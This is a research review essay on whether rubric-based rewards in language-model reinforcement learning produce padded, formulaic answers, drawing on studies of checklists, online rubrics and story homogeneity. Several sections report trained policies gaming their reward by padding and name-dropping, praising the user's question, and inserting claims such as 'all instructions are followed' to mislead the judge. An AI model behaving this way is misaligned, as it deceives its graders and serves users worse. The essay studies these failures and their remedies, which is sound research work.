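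*Eat Your Precision* makes the same point using two terms from search engines. Recall is the share of the wanted material that an answer includes, and precision is the share of the answer that is wanted. A rubric reward mostly measures recall. Suppose an answer covers everything on the rubric in ten sentences, and the model adds ten more that are irrelevant or wrong. Recall stays at 100% and precision falls by half, but the reward doesn't change unless a criterion forbids what the new sentences contain.

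The table also contains the best argument against this. Criteria that require specific assertions make up about half the weight. One requires the answer to state that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass during pregnancy, and the policy can't meet it with boilerplate because it has to produce the relevant fact. Before training, the model in this study met only 21% of such criteria by weight, compared with 54% of those on style. Disclaimers and style together account for less than a fifth of the weight, so a reward like this should favor answers crammed with facts over empty ones.

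The strength of that reply depends partly on the judge. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes "Vacuous Credit", in which a judge gives empty assurances or generic safety advice a high score on a criterion even though the required content is entirely missing. With such a judge, boilerplate can earn reward even on a criterion that calls for a specific fact.

The categories are also rough. The HealthBench examples under style include the statement that non-health professionals "have low health literacy", which isn't a requirement on the answer. But misclassified items would have to be very common, and nearly all in one direction, for the rubric to be balanced despite the 90% figure.

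### One template for many prompts

If the argument so far is right, answers will be padded, but they won't necessarily be similar. A policy could pad an answer about fevers with facts about fevers and an answer about dice with facts about dice. Padding becomes formulaic only if the same material earns reward on many prompts.

Yang and colleagues argue that rubric rewards do produce rubric-shaped answers. Many criteria in large training sets are generic, such as "uses clear language" and "well-organized", because it is hard to keep every criterion specific at that scale. A shortcut that meets a generic criterion is reinforced on every prompt that includes it. For example, a policy that learns to open each answer with a tidy bulleted summary meets "well-organized" every time, whatever the summary contains.

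The length of training makes this more plausible. The main runs in Yang and colleagues' study lasted 600 steps, or about 1.3 passes through the training prompts, so the policy met most prompts only once or twice. Because it also never saw the rubrics, it had far more opportunity to learn what thousands of them had in common than what any one contained.

Yang and colleagues print two rubrics that show how much formatting a rubric can require. The first is for a question about the probability of rolling a number that is neither odd nor a multiple of 5. The answer is 1/2, but one criterion requires at least four numbered sections with descriptive headings. The second is for a question about the typical age of children with nursemaid's elbow, a common injury in toddlers. Its criteria require a separate section titled "Upper Age Limit", a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, the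 exact phrase "ligament laxity", and two medical names for the injury, each used at least twice. They also require a brief, direct statement of the age range "without unnecessary verbosity".

A person who asked either question would probably have been happy with two sentences. The subjects are unrelated, but both rubrics reward dividing the answer into sections and using some form of numbering. Shared criteria like these could produce a house style without anyone asking for one.

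This premise has the weakest evidence. Yang and colleagues write that many criteria are generic, but they don't count them, and two printed rubrics can't show what is typical. The closest figures, from Mahmoud and colleagues, are 11.3% of the weight on style and 8.4% on disclaimers. Not all of those criteria are generic, and some generic ones, such as a ban on medically incorrect statements, belong to other categories. A fair guess is that generic criteria carry about a fifth of the weight. That might be enough to produce rubric-shaped answers, since a shared criterion has many more chances to shape the policy than a specific one.

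### What single edits earn before training

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests the incentive directly, without training a model. It edits the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases to mirror what trained policies do, and records how the additive reward changes.

| Edit to the answer | Change in reward, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Name a concrete item without analyzing it | +7.3 |
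| Name only the topic | −0.4 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 |
| Reword without changing the meaning | +1.1 |

The last row, rewording, is a check on noise. Rewording shouldn't affect the reward, but it moved it by about one point, so the changes for the topic, the needless test and the deleted advice are too small to mean much. Naming an item had a clearly larger effect, with a 95% interval from 5.9 to 8.7 points. If the effects simply add, an answer that drops its key advice and names one more item would score about six points higher.

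This is the best evidence for the fixed-price argument. The needless test also fits the point about absence criteria, since an answer loses no points for including it when no criterion forbids it. The result for deleted advice is less clear than it looks. The edit removes the answer's key sentence, but the answer may give the same advice elsewhere. The untrained model also met few of the criteria, so its answers had little credit to lose.

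The same study also tested a more substantial edit, which added correct and relevant material that no criterion required. This raised the reward by 22.7 points in medicine, about three times as much as naming an item did, and by 18.9 points in writing, 17.9 in general dialogue and 10.8 in science. Naming an item raised the reward by only 2.4 points in dialogue and had no detectable effect in writing or science. In science, 195 of the 300 naming edits left the reward unchanged because those criteria require things like derivations.

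The claim that rubrics reward name-dropping holds mainly in medicine, while the broader claim that they reward unrequested additions holds in all four areas. An answer lengthened by true and relevant facts is still rubric-shaped, but it has substance, and some readers will like it.

The edits also show that a generic criterion can work against padding. The study added one criterion to every checklist, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Its weight was between a fifth and a half of all the others combined. Naming an item then raised the score by 3.0 points instead of 7.3, and the needless test lowered the score by 4.6. The scoring was still additive and the new criterion was the same for every prompt, so neither feature has to reward padding, and much depends on what the shared criteria require.

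These arguments concern what the reward favors, and a policy may not learn everything its reward favors. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes its reasoning as an argument about the objective, "not a convergence proof about the optimizer". For GRPO to reinforce name-dropping, some sampled answers have to do it more than others, and the extra points it earns have to stand out from the effects of other differences between the answers. The paper's own results show that the link between the reward and what the model learns can be loose. The writing reward gave almost as much credit for unrequested material as the medical reward did, yet training made the writing answers more appropriate to the request and the medical answers less so. The paper leaves the reason open.

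## The view that explicit criteria are a remedy for formulaic answers

Researchers who build rubric rewards tend to see them as a remedy for formulaic answers rather than a cause. They claim only that a rubric works better than alternatives such as having a judge give each answer a single overall score, or using a reward model, which learns from human preferences to predict which answers people will like. They don't claim that it captures everything a reader wants. A rubric could work better than both alternatives and still produce some rubric-shaped answers, so this view is compatible with much of the case against rubrics.

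The main argument is that a specific criterion leaves little room for style to affect the score. Gunjal and colleagues write that reward models tend to pick up superficial features such as length and formatting quirks. A judge that gives one overall score may have the same weakness, because it has no stated criteria to apply, and a confident tone and tidy headings make answers to nearly any prompt more appealing. But one of Gunjal and colleagues' medical rubrics requires a recommendation of about 150 mEq of sodium bicarbonate over the first four hours, and a polished answer without that recommendation doesn't meet the criterion.

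People can also read a rubric and change it. If researchers notice a stock opening in the highest-scoring answers, they can add a criterion against it, whereas a reward model that favors the opening has no single line they can find and delete.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what a single score can miss. The prompt asks for a Spanish translation of "Hello how are you doing?" One answer is a good translation, and the other is a jumble of fragments from several languages. A judge without a checklist gave both 100 out of 100. With a two-item checklist, the same judge gave them 95.2 and 0. Skywork, a leading reward model, was instead too sensitive, giving 33.1 and 8.0 to two similar, good sentences containing the word "dense". Those sentences scored 97.3 and 96.6 on the checklist. These are hand-picked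 cases, so the training results matter more.

### Rubrics compared with a single score

Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 20,000 medical prompts and 20,000 science prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In some runs they gave the judge only the question and the answer. In others they added a reference answer, four generic criteria, or a rubric specific to the prompt. In the best rubric version, the judge used the rubric to give one overall rating. This version's relative gains over rating from the question and answer alone were up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

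The four generic criteria were correctness, completeness, concision and usefulness. They worked less well than the specific rubrics, which supports the argument for writing separate criteria for each prompt.

Most of these rubrics started from a reference answer, so some of their benefit might come from that answer. In a follow-up, Gunjal and colleagues trained on one part of HealthBench and tested on another. Training with the plain rating gave a score of 23.9%. Giving the judge a reference answer raised this to 31.7%, a rubric written without a reference answer raised it to 32.0%, and a rubric written with one raised it to 35.9%. A rubric and a reference answer each added about eight points alone, and 12 together. The rubric written without a reference answer scored only 0.3 points higher than the judge with a reference answer, although Gunjal and colleagues say that even their weakest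 rubric method "significantly surpasses" that judge.

HealthBench is also an awkward test for this purpose because it scores answers with rubrics, and GPT-4o-mini graded both the training and the test answers. A model that had only learned to cover criteria, or to exploit this particular judge, would do well on it. GPQA avoids this problem because its questions are multiple choice, but that also means it can't show whether the model's prose became formulaic.

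Removing the Pitfall items in the study left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to balance a rubric with absence criteria. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that a model writing a rubric in advance cannot easily predict which mistakes matter. Their instructions may also have contributed. They told the rubric writer to begin every pitfall with "Does not mention" or "Recommends", so many of the pitfalls probably penalized answers for leaving something out, as presence criteria do.

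Viswanathan and colleagues compared checklists with a wider range of rewards. They took 130,000 requests from real conversations with chatbots, collected answers of varying quality, and had a large model list the ways an answer could fail. A judge then scored two new answers to each request on every item, aided by small programs that checked things a computer can count. They used direct preference optimization to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair. For comparison, they trained the same model on preferences from other sources.

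| Source of feedback | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard, adjusted for style | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.4 | 78.1 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Judge's overall score | 70.3 | 76.1 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| Skywork reward model | 69.5 | 82.0 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| Checklist | 75.3 | 84.1 | 48.4 | 37.1 |

FollowBench and InFoBench check answers against explicit requirements, while Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval compare answers without a rubric. Their adjusted scores are meant to remove the advantage that longer or more heavily formatted answers have with the judge.

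The fairest comparison is between the checklist and the overall score, because the same judge produced both. The checklist did better on all four tests, so listing what to look for seems to help a judge.

The checklist did less well against the Skywork reward model, beating it on the two tests made up of requirements but losing on the two rubric-free ones. On AlpacaEval, adjusting for style and length cut Skywork's gain over the starting model by about half, from 11.3 points to 5.3, but the checklist's adjusted gain was only 0.9. Skywork therefore kept its lead, which should have disappeared if reward models succeeded mainly by teaching a pleasing style.

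Training on the checklist improved more than layout. On FollowBench, the largest gain was on content requirements, where the pass rate rose from 60.0% to 66.4%. The pass rate on format requirements rose from 60.0% to 64.0%. Training on Skywork's preferences lowered the content pass rate to 52.8%.

One reason checklists do well here is that their items come from the user's own request. If someone asks for five hikes, shortest first, with a time for each, a checklist that repeats those requirements is unlikely to pull the answer away from what the person wanted. The answers in *Autorubric* that became a third shorter were also responses to prompts with many explicit requirements. Medical rubrics are different, because the patient asks one question and someone else decides on thirty things that a good answer might contain. Explicit criteria should therefore work best as a remedy when they restate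 the request, since criteria that add to it leave the most room for rubric-shaped answers.

### Using rubrics to change the tone

Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) make the most direct claim that rubrics can remedy formulaic writing in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*. They built a collection of more than 10,000 rubrics and trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on just over 5,000 examples. They say this reduced the "AI-like" and didactic tone common in chatbots and made the answers more human and expressive.

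Some of their rubrics describe a style. The one for "Plain Narrative" calls for short, simple sentences, concrete details and restrained emotion, and the judge must treat any hint of artificiality as a significant failure. The judge rates three broad criteria from 1 to 5 instead of working through a checklist of facts.

The evidence for the change of tone is a set of sample answers. One prompt is "When in your life have you felt the most alive?" The untrained model writes that it doesn't have experiences as humans do and includes a question about the user's. The trained model writes a story about a solo trek in the Swiss Alps, in which the narrator's body is "a symphony of ache" and the mountain is "not a place of danger, but of dialogue".

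The story is livelier than the original answer, but it doesn't seem to fit the rubric. Its sentences are long and ornate, and its emotion isn't restrained. The "not this, but that" construction, which many readers now take as a sign of AI writing, comes back in the next sentence. The model has also invented an experience. One story isn't enough to support a general conclusion, but Huang and colleagues chose this one to illustrate their success. In this example at least, training seems to have replaced one machine-like manner with another, even though the rubric included an instruction for the judge to reject clichés.

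On seven benchmarks, the model's average score rose from 65.3 to 70.5, above the 68.1 of DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. More than a third of the total gain came from Judgemark, which tests how well a model judges creative writing rather than how well it writes. The two writing benchmarks rose by 4.1 and 4.5 points. One of them, WritingBench, is also rubric-based, since it uses a model to score each text against criteria generated for the request. Huang and colleagues also collected human feedback on a large scale and found that the benchmarks didn't consistently reflect it, but they published no figures from that feedback.

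Huang and colleagues' own training also produced formulas. The policy learned to raise its reward by praising the user's question at the start and by describing its own answer as, for example, well-structured and comprehensive. They discovered these tricks by examining answers with suspiciously high rewards, then added a filter that gives zero reward to any answer containing either one. They report that training became more stable and could run for longer, but not how common the tricks were before and after the filter was added.

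Criteria for different kinds of writing can also conflict. A model trained only on creativity and empathy rubrics lost 6.0 points on Collie and 5.9 on IFEval, both tests of following strict instructions. A model trained only on instruction-following rubrics lost 2.2 points on a test of emotional intelligence. Huang and colleagues call this the "seesaw effect", and they addressed it by teaching instruction following first and creative writing afterwards.

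### Criteria against known tricks

In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) at Meta report the same kind of boasting. Early in their experiments, the policy added lines such as "all instructions are followed" to mislead the judge. In response, the researchers added two criteria to every prompt. One requires the answer to be free of "weird artifacts" such as long self-evaluations, and the other requires the last sentence to be complete.

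He and colleagues say the new criteria "fully address" the problem, but they support this by describing what the model does without the criteria, without giving a count. The complete method, which also included a specially trained judge, raised Llama 4 Maverick's score from 51.4% to 58.1% on AdvancedIF, a benchmark in which a model checks answers against criteria written by people. On IFEval, where a program checks them, the score went from 89.9 to 90.0, although there was little room left to improve.

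The policy that Viswanathan and colleagues trained sometimes gamed its reward in a different way, by writing a high-level overview of an answer instead of the answer. They added a "universal requirement" to every checklist, with the maximum weight, that the answer address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic information, and suit the context. They didn't measure its effect separately, but a later study did.

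### Rubrics that change during training

That later study, *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025), starts from the familiar problem that a rubric's author can't list every fault in advance. If a rubric gives 9 points for saying that carbon dioxide turns limewater milky, an answer that says so and adds an unnecessary fact about solubility still gets all 9.

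Their method writes new criteria during training. For each prompt, a language model compares eight pairs of answers, each with one answer from the current policy and one from an earlier version of it. The model lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into criteria, with instructions to look for what separates helpful answers from those that game the system. About eight new criteria remain after duplicates are removed, and these are added to the rubric before the policy's next update.

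Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with this method and several simpler ones. The first results column below shows scores on human-written rubrics for prompts not used in training. The other columns show rubric-free comparisons.

| Reward | Rubric score | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.4 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
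| Judge's overall score | 58.8 | 42.2 | 26.9 | 51.0 |
| Human-written rubrics | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| Human-written rubrics + universal requirement | 59.4 | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 |
| Human-written rubrics + new criteria (compared with starting model) | 62.7 | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 |
| Human-written rubrics + new criteria (compared with previous step) | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

The row for human-written rubrics is evidence against the idea that specific criteria are enough. Training on them raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 16.4 points, but none of that gain remains after adjusting for length. The rubrics were careful, averaging 10 criteria per prompt, but they still left plenty of room for longer answers to win. Using the judge's overall score as the reward did slightly worse on every measure, so the rubrics were still the better reward.

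Adding the universal requirement lowered the rubric score by 1.6 points and the raw win rate by 2.0, but raised the length-adjusted win rate by 2.3. This pattern would be expected if the policy padded its answers less. A researcher who looked only at the rubric score would have concluded that the requirement made the answers worse.

The new criteria did best overall. Rezaei and colleagues highlight a rise to 55.0 on AlpacaEval and to 31.5 after adjusting for length, but the two scores come from different versions of the method. On the length-adjusted measure, the new criteria beat the universal requirement by only 0.1 or 1.2 points, depending on the version, so one fixed sentence about staying on topic achieved most of what a constantly growing rubric did. The new criteria had a clearer lead on Arena-Hard, although those scores aren't adjusted for style.

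Some of the new criteria directly discourage rubric-shaped answers. One rewards a response that "avoids over-specification and over-enumeration". Others reward structural organization, which could easily lead the model back to a template.

*AMARIS* (2026) also revises its rubrics during training, and its prompts show how people could audit such a system. One set of "anchor" criteria stays fixed while a second set adapts. The prompt includes instructions to avoid drastic changes when the policy is learning well and there is no sign of hacking, to keep the set of criteria concise and free of duplicates, and to note the lessons learned from each revision. The sample note describes a criterion for wit as "prone to sarcasm hacks", a specific diagnosis that would be hard to get from a reward model.

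### Attacking a rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to look for flaws in a rubric before a policy can exploit them. One model, the attacker, writes an answer meant to pass every criterion but still serve the user badly. If the answer passes and an independent judge confirms that it has a serious defect, a third model revises the rubric. The revision is accepted only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are intact. The process can run for up to seven rounds.

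In their simplest example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but puts it in Asia. A rubric that checks only the name of the capital gives the answer full marks.

The first test measured how often the rubrics gave the better of two answers a higher score. Across nine sets of answer pairs, average accuracy rose from 70.1% for unrepaired rubrics to 77.1% for repaired ones. The rubrics hardly grew, and on one benchmark the average went from 4.36 criteria to 4.66. Rubric length matters because each added presence criterion gives a policy one more thing to mention.

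This works well only if the attacker writes an actual answer. When it only described possible defects, accuracy reached just 71.7%. Gunjal and colleagues' pitfalls may have failed for the same reason, since the model that wrote them also predicted mistakes without testing whether an answer containing them could earn full marks.

*Chasing the Tail*, a method for writing criteria that distinguish excellent answers from good ones, was the strongest competitor at 74.0%. The method suits GRPO because a criterion that every answer in a group meets provides no training signal.

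Yang, Zhang and colleagues then trained three small models on each kind of rubric. The repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate was 28.9 before training, 30.2 with unrepaired rubrics, 31.9 with *Chasing the Tail* and 33.6 with repaired rubrics. Without the adjustment, *Chasing the Tail* slightly outperformed the repaired rubrics, at 40.0 to 39.6, so longer answers probably accounted for more of its success than of theirs. Repair helped Qwen3-4B less, raising its adjusted win rate from 41.7 to 42.4.

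Three of the 15 comparisons used BiGGen-Bench, where a judge scores each answer against criteria written for the prompt. The other 12, on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, used no rubrics. Their results are some of the more convincing evidence for the remedy, because the gains remained after adjusting for length and style. Even the unrepaired rubrics improved the adjusted win rate, unlike the human-written ones in Rezaei and colleagues' study. The shorter lists may explain the difference, but the two studies also used different training prompts.

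### Criteria for creative writing

Creative writing is a hard case for explicit criteria, because much of what makes a story good is difficult to list in advance. Zhao, Zu and colleagues (2026), in *Writer-R1*, try to address this by deriving a new rubric from each writing request. A language model first proposes 15 to 20 qualities that the text should have, then merges overlapping ones until 5 to 8 remain, so that the reward doesn't count the same quality twice. Finally, it describes weak, middling and strong work for each quality.

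The writer model's prompt includes this rubric both during and after training. A second small model supplies the rubric for new requests, so the user only has to type the request.

On WritingBench, a 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.681 to 0.863 overall and from 0.64 to 0.84 in literature and art. Reinforcement learning accounted for only 0.047 of the overall gain. Most of the rest came from an earlier stage in which the model imitated high-scoring texts by a larger model, with the rubrics in view. Rubric quality mattered a lot at that stage. Rubrics that a model had written in a single step led to a score of 0.719, slightly below the 0.725 from imitation without any rubric.

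Like Writer-R1, WritingBench generates criteria from the request and has a model apply them. It doesn't use Writer-R1's rubrics, but the two sets of criteria probably overlap a good deal. A model shown one set before writing should score well on the other, whether or not a reader would enjoy the result.

Zhao and colleagues had four experts score the texts without knowing which model had written them, and the average for the 4-billion-parameter model rose from 0.546 to 0.708. This makes it unlikely that the model had only learned to fool an automatic judge. But the experts used the same criteria, scale and scoring rules as the automatic judges, so their scores weren't independent of the rubric. On HelloBench, another test of long texts, the gain was smaller, from 0.641 to 0.700, and the texts became 23% longer. Someone who read several of the stories would first notice how much they resemble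 each other, but none of these scores measures that.

### Developers that use rubric rewards

Huang and colleagues' paper is Ant Group's own technical report on Rubicon-preview, a model the Chinese technology company released, and it confirms that rubric rewards were part of the model's training. The evidence from Meta is less direct. He and colleagues trained Llama 4 Maverick with rubric rewards on Meta's internal systems, so the company clearly has the means to train models this way, but their research paper doesn't establish that any publicly available Llama model was trained this way. Some of the work on checklists took place at Apple, but it used a Qwen model from another company.

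The other training experiments here used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, much smaller than the systems most people use. A larger model might need fewer criteria to write well, or might exploit the criteria in ways a small one can't.

Scale AI, an American company that supplies training data to AI developers, published *Rubrics as Rewards* and the work on online rubrics. In May 2026 it also published the study of reward hacking by Mahmoud and colleagues, so some of the people who built these methods, including Gunjal and Rezaei, have also investigated how they fail. Mahmoud and colleagues report that even strong judges with a rubric can favor answers that judges without one rate worse overall.

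## The view that formulaic prose comes from elsewhere in training

On the third view, a model has already learned its formulas before reinforcement learning begins. Most of the models in these experiments wrote like chatbots before any training on rubric rewards. The checklist study and the work on online rubrics, for example, both started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Such a model begins as a base model, which has only learned to continue web pages, books and other documents. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to imitate example answers, and preference training, often by direct preference optimization (DPO), trains it to favor the better of two answers. Reinforcement learning usually comes last, and most rubric rewards are used at that stage.

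### How similar the stories are

Much of the evidence comes from fiction, which suits the question because a story has no right answer. Dhingra (2026) points out in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* that whether similar outputs are good or bad depends on the request. Everyone who asks for the capital of France should get the same answer, but people who ask for a story expect one of their own.

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) tested five versions of the prompt "Write a story" on a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model and three commercial ones, GPT-5.4-Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They ran each version 1,000 times per model. Of the 20,000 stories, 51.2% contained the word "lighthouse", 48.1% contained "keeper" and 26.5% had a character called Elias. Claude gave 56% of its stories the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

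At least one of just 11 words, including those three, appeared in 88.3% of the stories. That figure slightly overstates the support for the thesis, because Hamilton and Mimno chose the words for being common in these same stories, and the list includes ordinary words such as "baker" and "mayor". The comparison with published novels is more convincing. "Elias" appears 2,428 times per million words in the generated stories and 2.7 times per million in the novels.

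Model stories resemble each other in narrative as well as in names. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), annotators read a reference story and decided which of two others had the more similar narrative. All the stories were responses to prompts from a Reddit writing forum. The annotators overwhelmingly matched model stories with other model stories, especially ones by the same model, while the human stories were less alike. Neither negative prompting nor a higher temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, did much to reduce the similarity.

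*Echoes in AI* (2025) describes a similar experience with GPT-4, which wrote 100 continuations of a very short Kafka story. Any one of them might seem original, but reading many is deflating because the same plot elements recur. Russell and colleagues (2026) studied how AI stories are built. *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) summarizes their results as showing that AI stories over-explain their themes, favor tidy, single-track plots, and occupy a narrow part of the range that human stories cover.

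None of this measures headings, disclaimers or stock summaries, which are the usual signs of a rubric-shaped answer. Studies of essays are more relevant. Dhingra cites one in which each extra model-written essay added less new content than each extra human essay did, and another in which people wrote more similar essays with an aligned model than with a base model. The aligned model in the second study was InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on people's preferences in 2022, so the rubric rewards of 2025 can't have made those essays similar.

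### A preference for familiar text

In preference training, people, or models standing in for them, judge which of two answers is better. Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that people systematically prefer familiar text, a tendency they call typicality bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarizes their evidence that annotators tend to favor the answer to which a base model assigns a higher probability, even when both answers are equally correct.

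A small bias of this kind can have a large effect, as a short calculation shows. Suppose the reward for an answer $y$ is its quality $q(y)$ plus a bonus for familiarity, $\alpha \log p(y)$, where $p(y)$ is the probability that the starting model writes it. Training usually also includes a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving away from the starting model. The policy that does best on this combination is

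$$\pi(y) \propto p(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{\,q(y)/\beta}$$

A starting model might use three equally good ways to open a story 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, the exponent is 2, and the shares become 66%, 24% and 11%. If $\alpha$ is twice $\beta$, they become 78%, 17% and 5%. In both cases the most common opening becomes more common, although nobody thinks it is better than the others.

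Collecting more preferences doesn't solve the problem, because even a reward model that predicted people's choices perfectly would reproduce their taste for conventional writing. But the calculation gives only the direction of the effect, and its size depends on how strong the bias is compared with the penalty. People's taste for conventional writing may also be partly reasonable, since familiar wording is often easier to read.

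If typicality bias is the main cause, rubrics might even help, since specific criteria leave less room for a judge's taste.

The loss of variety doesn't seem to be permanent either. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a technique called verbalized sampling, in which the user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, and then picks one at random according to those probabilities. This avoids the collapse without retraining, so the model must still be able to write the less typical jokes.

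### Where the lighthouses come from

A general preference for the familiar doesn't explain why the keeper is called Elias, an uncommon name in both novels and web text. Hamilton and Mimno searched for the name in the training data of Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which, unlike companies such as OpenAI and Google, publishes all the data it trains on. The table shows how often the name occurs per million words.

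| Word | Published novels | Web fiction in pretraining data | Stories in later training data | Stories by the four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 2,428 |
| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 1,221 |
| lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 3,005 |

The names are far more common in the stories used after pretraining than on the web, so a model could plausibly have learned them from those stories. But "lighthouse" is only about twice as common there as on the web, and the models use it 300 times as often as the stories do, so something in training must amplify it.

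Hamilton and Mimno suspect the alignment stages. At least one of the 11 words appears in 3.0% of the stories used for supervised fine-tuning, 8.0% of those used for DPO and 10.9% of those used for reinforcement learning. The DPO and reinforcement learning datasets are much smaller (6,876 and 3,408 stories, compared with 68,674 for supervised fine-tuning), but each story in them may have more influence.

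The evidence is suggestive but incomplete, because for DPO Hamilton and Mimno counted only the answers that the training data marks as preferred. DPO trains on the difference between preferred and rejected answers, so if Elias is just as common in the rejected ones, it would not push the model toward that name. Hamilton and Mimno say that how often the words occur in training data can't explain how the models use them. Some later papers go further and cite this work as having traced the lighthouse stories to their source.

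They guess instead that a model that learns to avoid copyrighted characters and sex may end up writing about lighthouse keepers, since many of the stories in the later data are fan fiction or contain adult material. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that they allowed each fictional character at most 10 appearances in their chat prompts for reinforcement learning. One character, Natsuki, had appeared 1,284 times. This is consistent with the guess but doesn't test it.

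### Imitation, and rewards without rubrics

Supervised fine-tuning could also produce a house style, because the example answers often come from very few writers. Ettinger and colleagues used about 2.2 million prompts to fine-tune the version of Olmo 3 that answers without a long reasoning trace. They replaced example answers written by older GPT models with new ones from GPT-4.1. A model trained to imitate GPT-4.1 will presumably pick up its style as well as its knowledge.

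Studies disagree about whether supervised fine-tuning or preference training reduces variety more. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) cites experiments by Kirk and colleagues (2024) in which diversity held up during supervised fine-tuning and dropped when training on human feedback began. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a similar result for DPO. After alignment, repeated answers to 40% to 79% of TruthfulQA questions all meant the same thing. That isn't necessarily bad, since TruthfulQA tests factual accuracy.

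However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that when models lose variety depends on the model family, and that some families lose the most during supervised fine-tuning. It also reports that collapse isn't inevitable, and that outputs can be more varied than the text they are supposed to match, depending on the model and the data.

Reinforcement learning may narrow a model's answers even when the reward is only for being correct. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar work this out mathematically. Let $p_a$ and $p_b$ be the probabilities of two different correct solutions, and let $\phi_a$ and $\phi_b$ be how strongly training favors each. Ignoring any bonus for variety, their ratio changes according to

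$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_a}{p_b} = \phi_a - \phi_b$$

In STaR, a method that trains a model on its own correct solutions, the more common solution has the higher $\phi$, so a small early lead grows until the model produces only that solution. In GRPO, both solutions have the same $\phi$, so the ratio of their probabilities should stay constant. But each training step uses a limited sample, so the ratio drifts at random, and a solution whose probability falls close to zero may never recover. By the same reasoning, a policy could settle on a single template during rubric training even if the rubric would have scored several others just as highly.

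In the analysis, DPO looks less harmful because it brings the probabilities of correct solutions closer together. This seems to conflict with the experiments that link DPO to lost variety. The two findings could both be true if DPO evens out the probabilities of the preferred answers but those answers are much alike.

Developers' incentives matter too. Ettinger and colleagues dislike the over-optimized style of models that do well on AlpacaEval, the benchmark that supplied many of the rubric-free comparisons above, but they say smaller labs need the attention that high scores bring. "We're incentivized to maximize the benchmark", they write, "even if we don't like it."

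### One model at four stages

Li and colleagues' study is the most detailed attempt to find out when the narrowing happens. They compared four versions of the same 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, saved after pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. This avoids the usual problem with comparing different models, which differ in many ways at once.

Each version had to finish stories written by people. Of these, 3,023 were short stories published in *The New Yorker* between 1945 and 2019, 230 came from workshops in which 28 recruited writers responded to prompts, and 100 came from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish. Li and colleagues cut every story after 40%, 60%, 80% and 90% of its sentences, had each version write five continuations from each cut, and compared these with the original endings.

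They measured how a story moves between topics, its emotion, and its style. For topics, shown in the first row of the table below, software turned each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the distance between the lists for neighboring sentences is the size of the jump. The standard deviation of the jumps divided by their average is high when a story lingers on one subject and then leaps to another, and low when it moves in even steps. For emotion, a classifier labeled each sentence. For style, a second program represented how the sentences were written, as far as possible without regard to their content.

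These are the results for *The New Yorker*:

| Measure | Human endings | Base | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of topic jumps | 0.104 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Sentences showing conflict, % | 20.0 | 46.6 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 7.7 |
| Sentences showing surprise or curiosity, % | 21.0 | 32.5 | 26.0 | 13.6 | 13.0 |
| Neutral sentences, % | 28.7 | 13.2 | 35.0 | 43.1 | 45.1 |
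| Variation in style between stories (human = 1) | 1.00 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Distance from human style | – | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Variation in style among five continuations of one opening (base = 1) | – | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.43 |

By the end of training, the model's stories moved more evenly than the human ones, had less conflict and were about half as varied in style. Most of these differences had appeared by the end of DPO. Reinforcement learning made the stories slightly more neutral and, if anything, slightly more varied in style.

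The trained model's endings also varied little with the kind of story it was continuing. In the human endings, the share of sentences showing conflict, surprise or curiosity was 41.0% for *The New Yorker*, 26.5% for the workshop stories and 23.2% for StoryStar. In the final model's endings, the shares were 20.7%, 19.5% and 17.3%. The largest gap between sources fell from 17.8 percentage points to 3.3.

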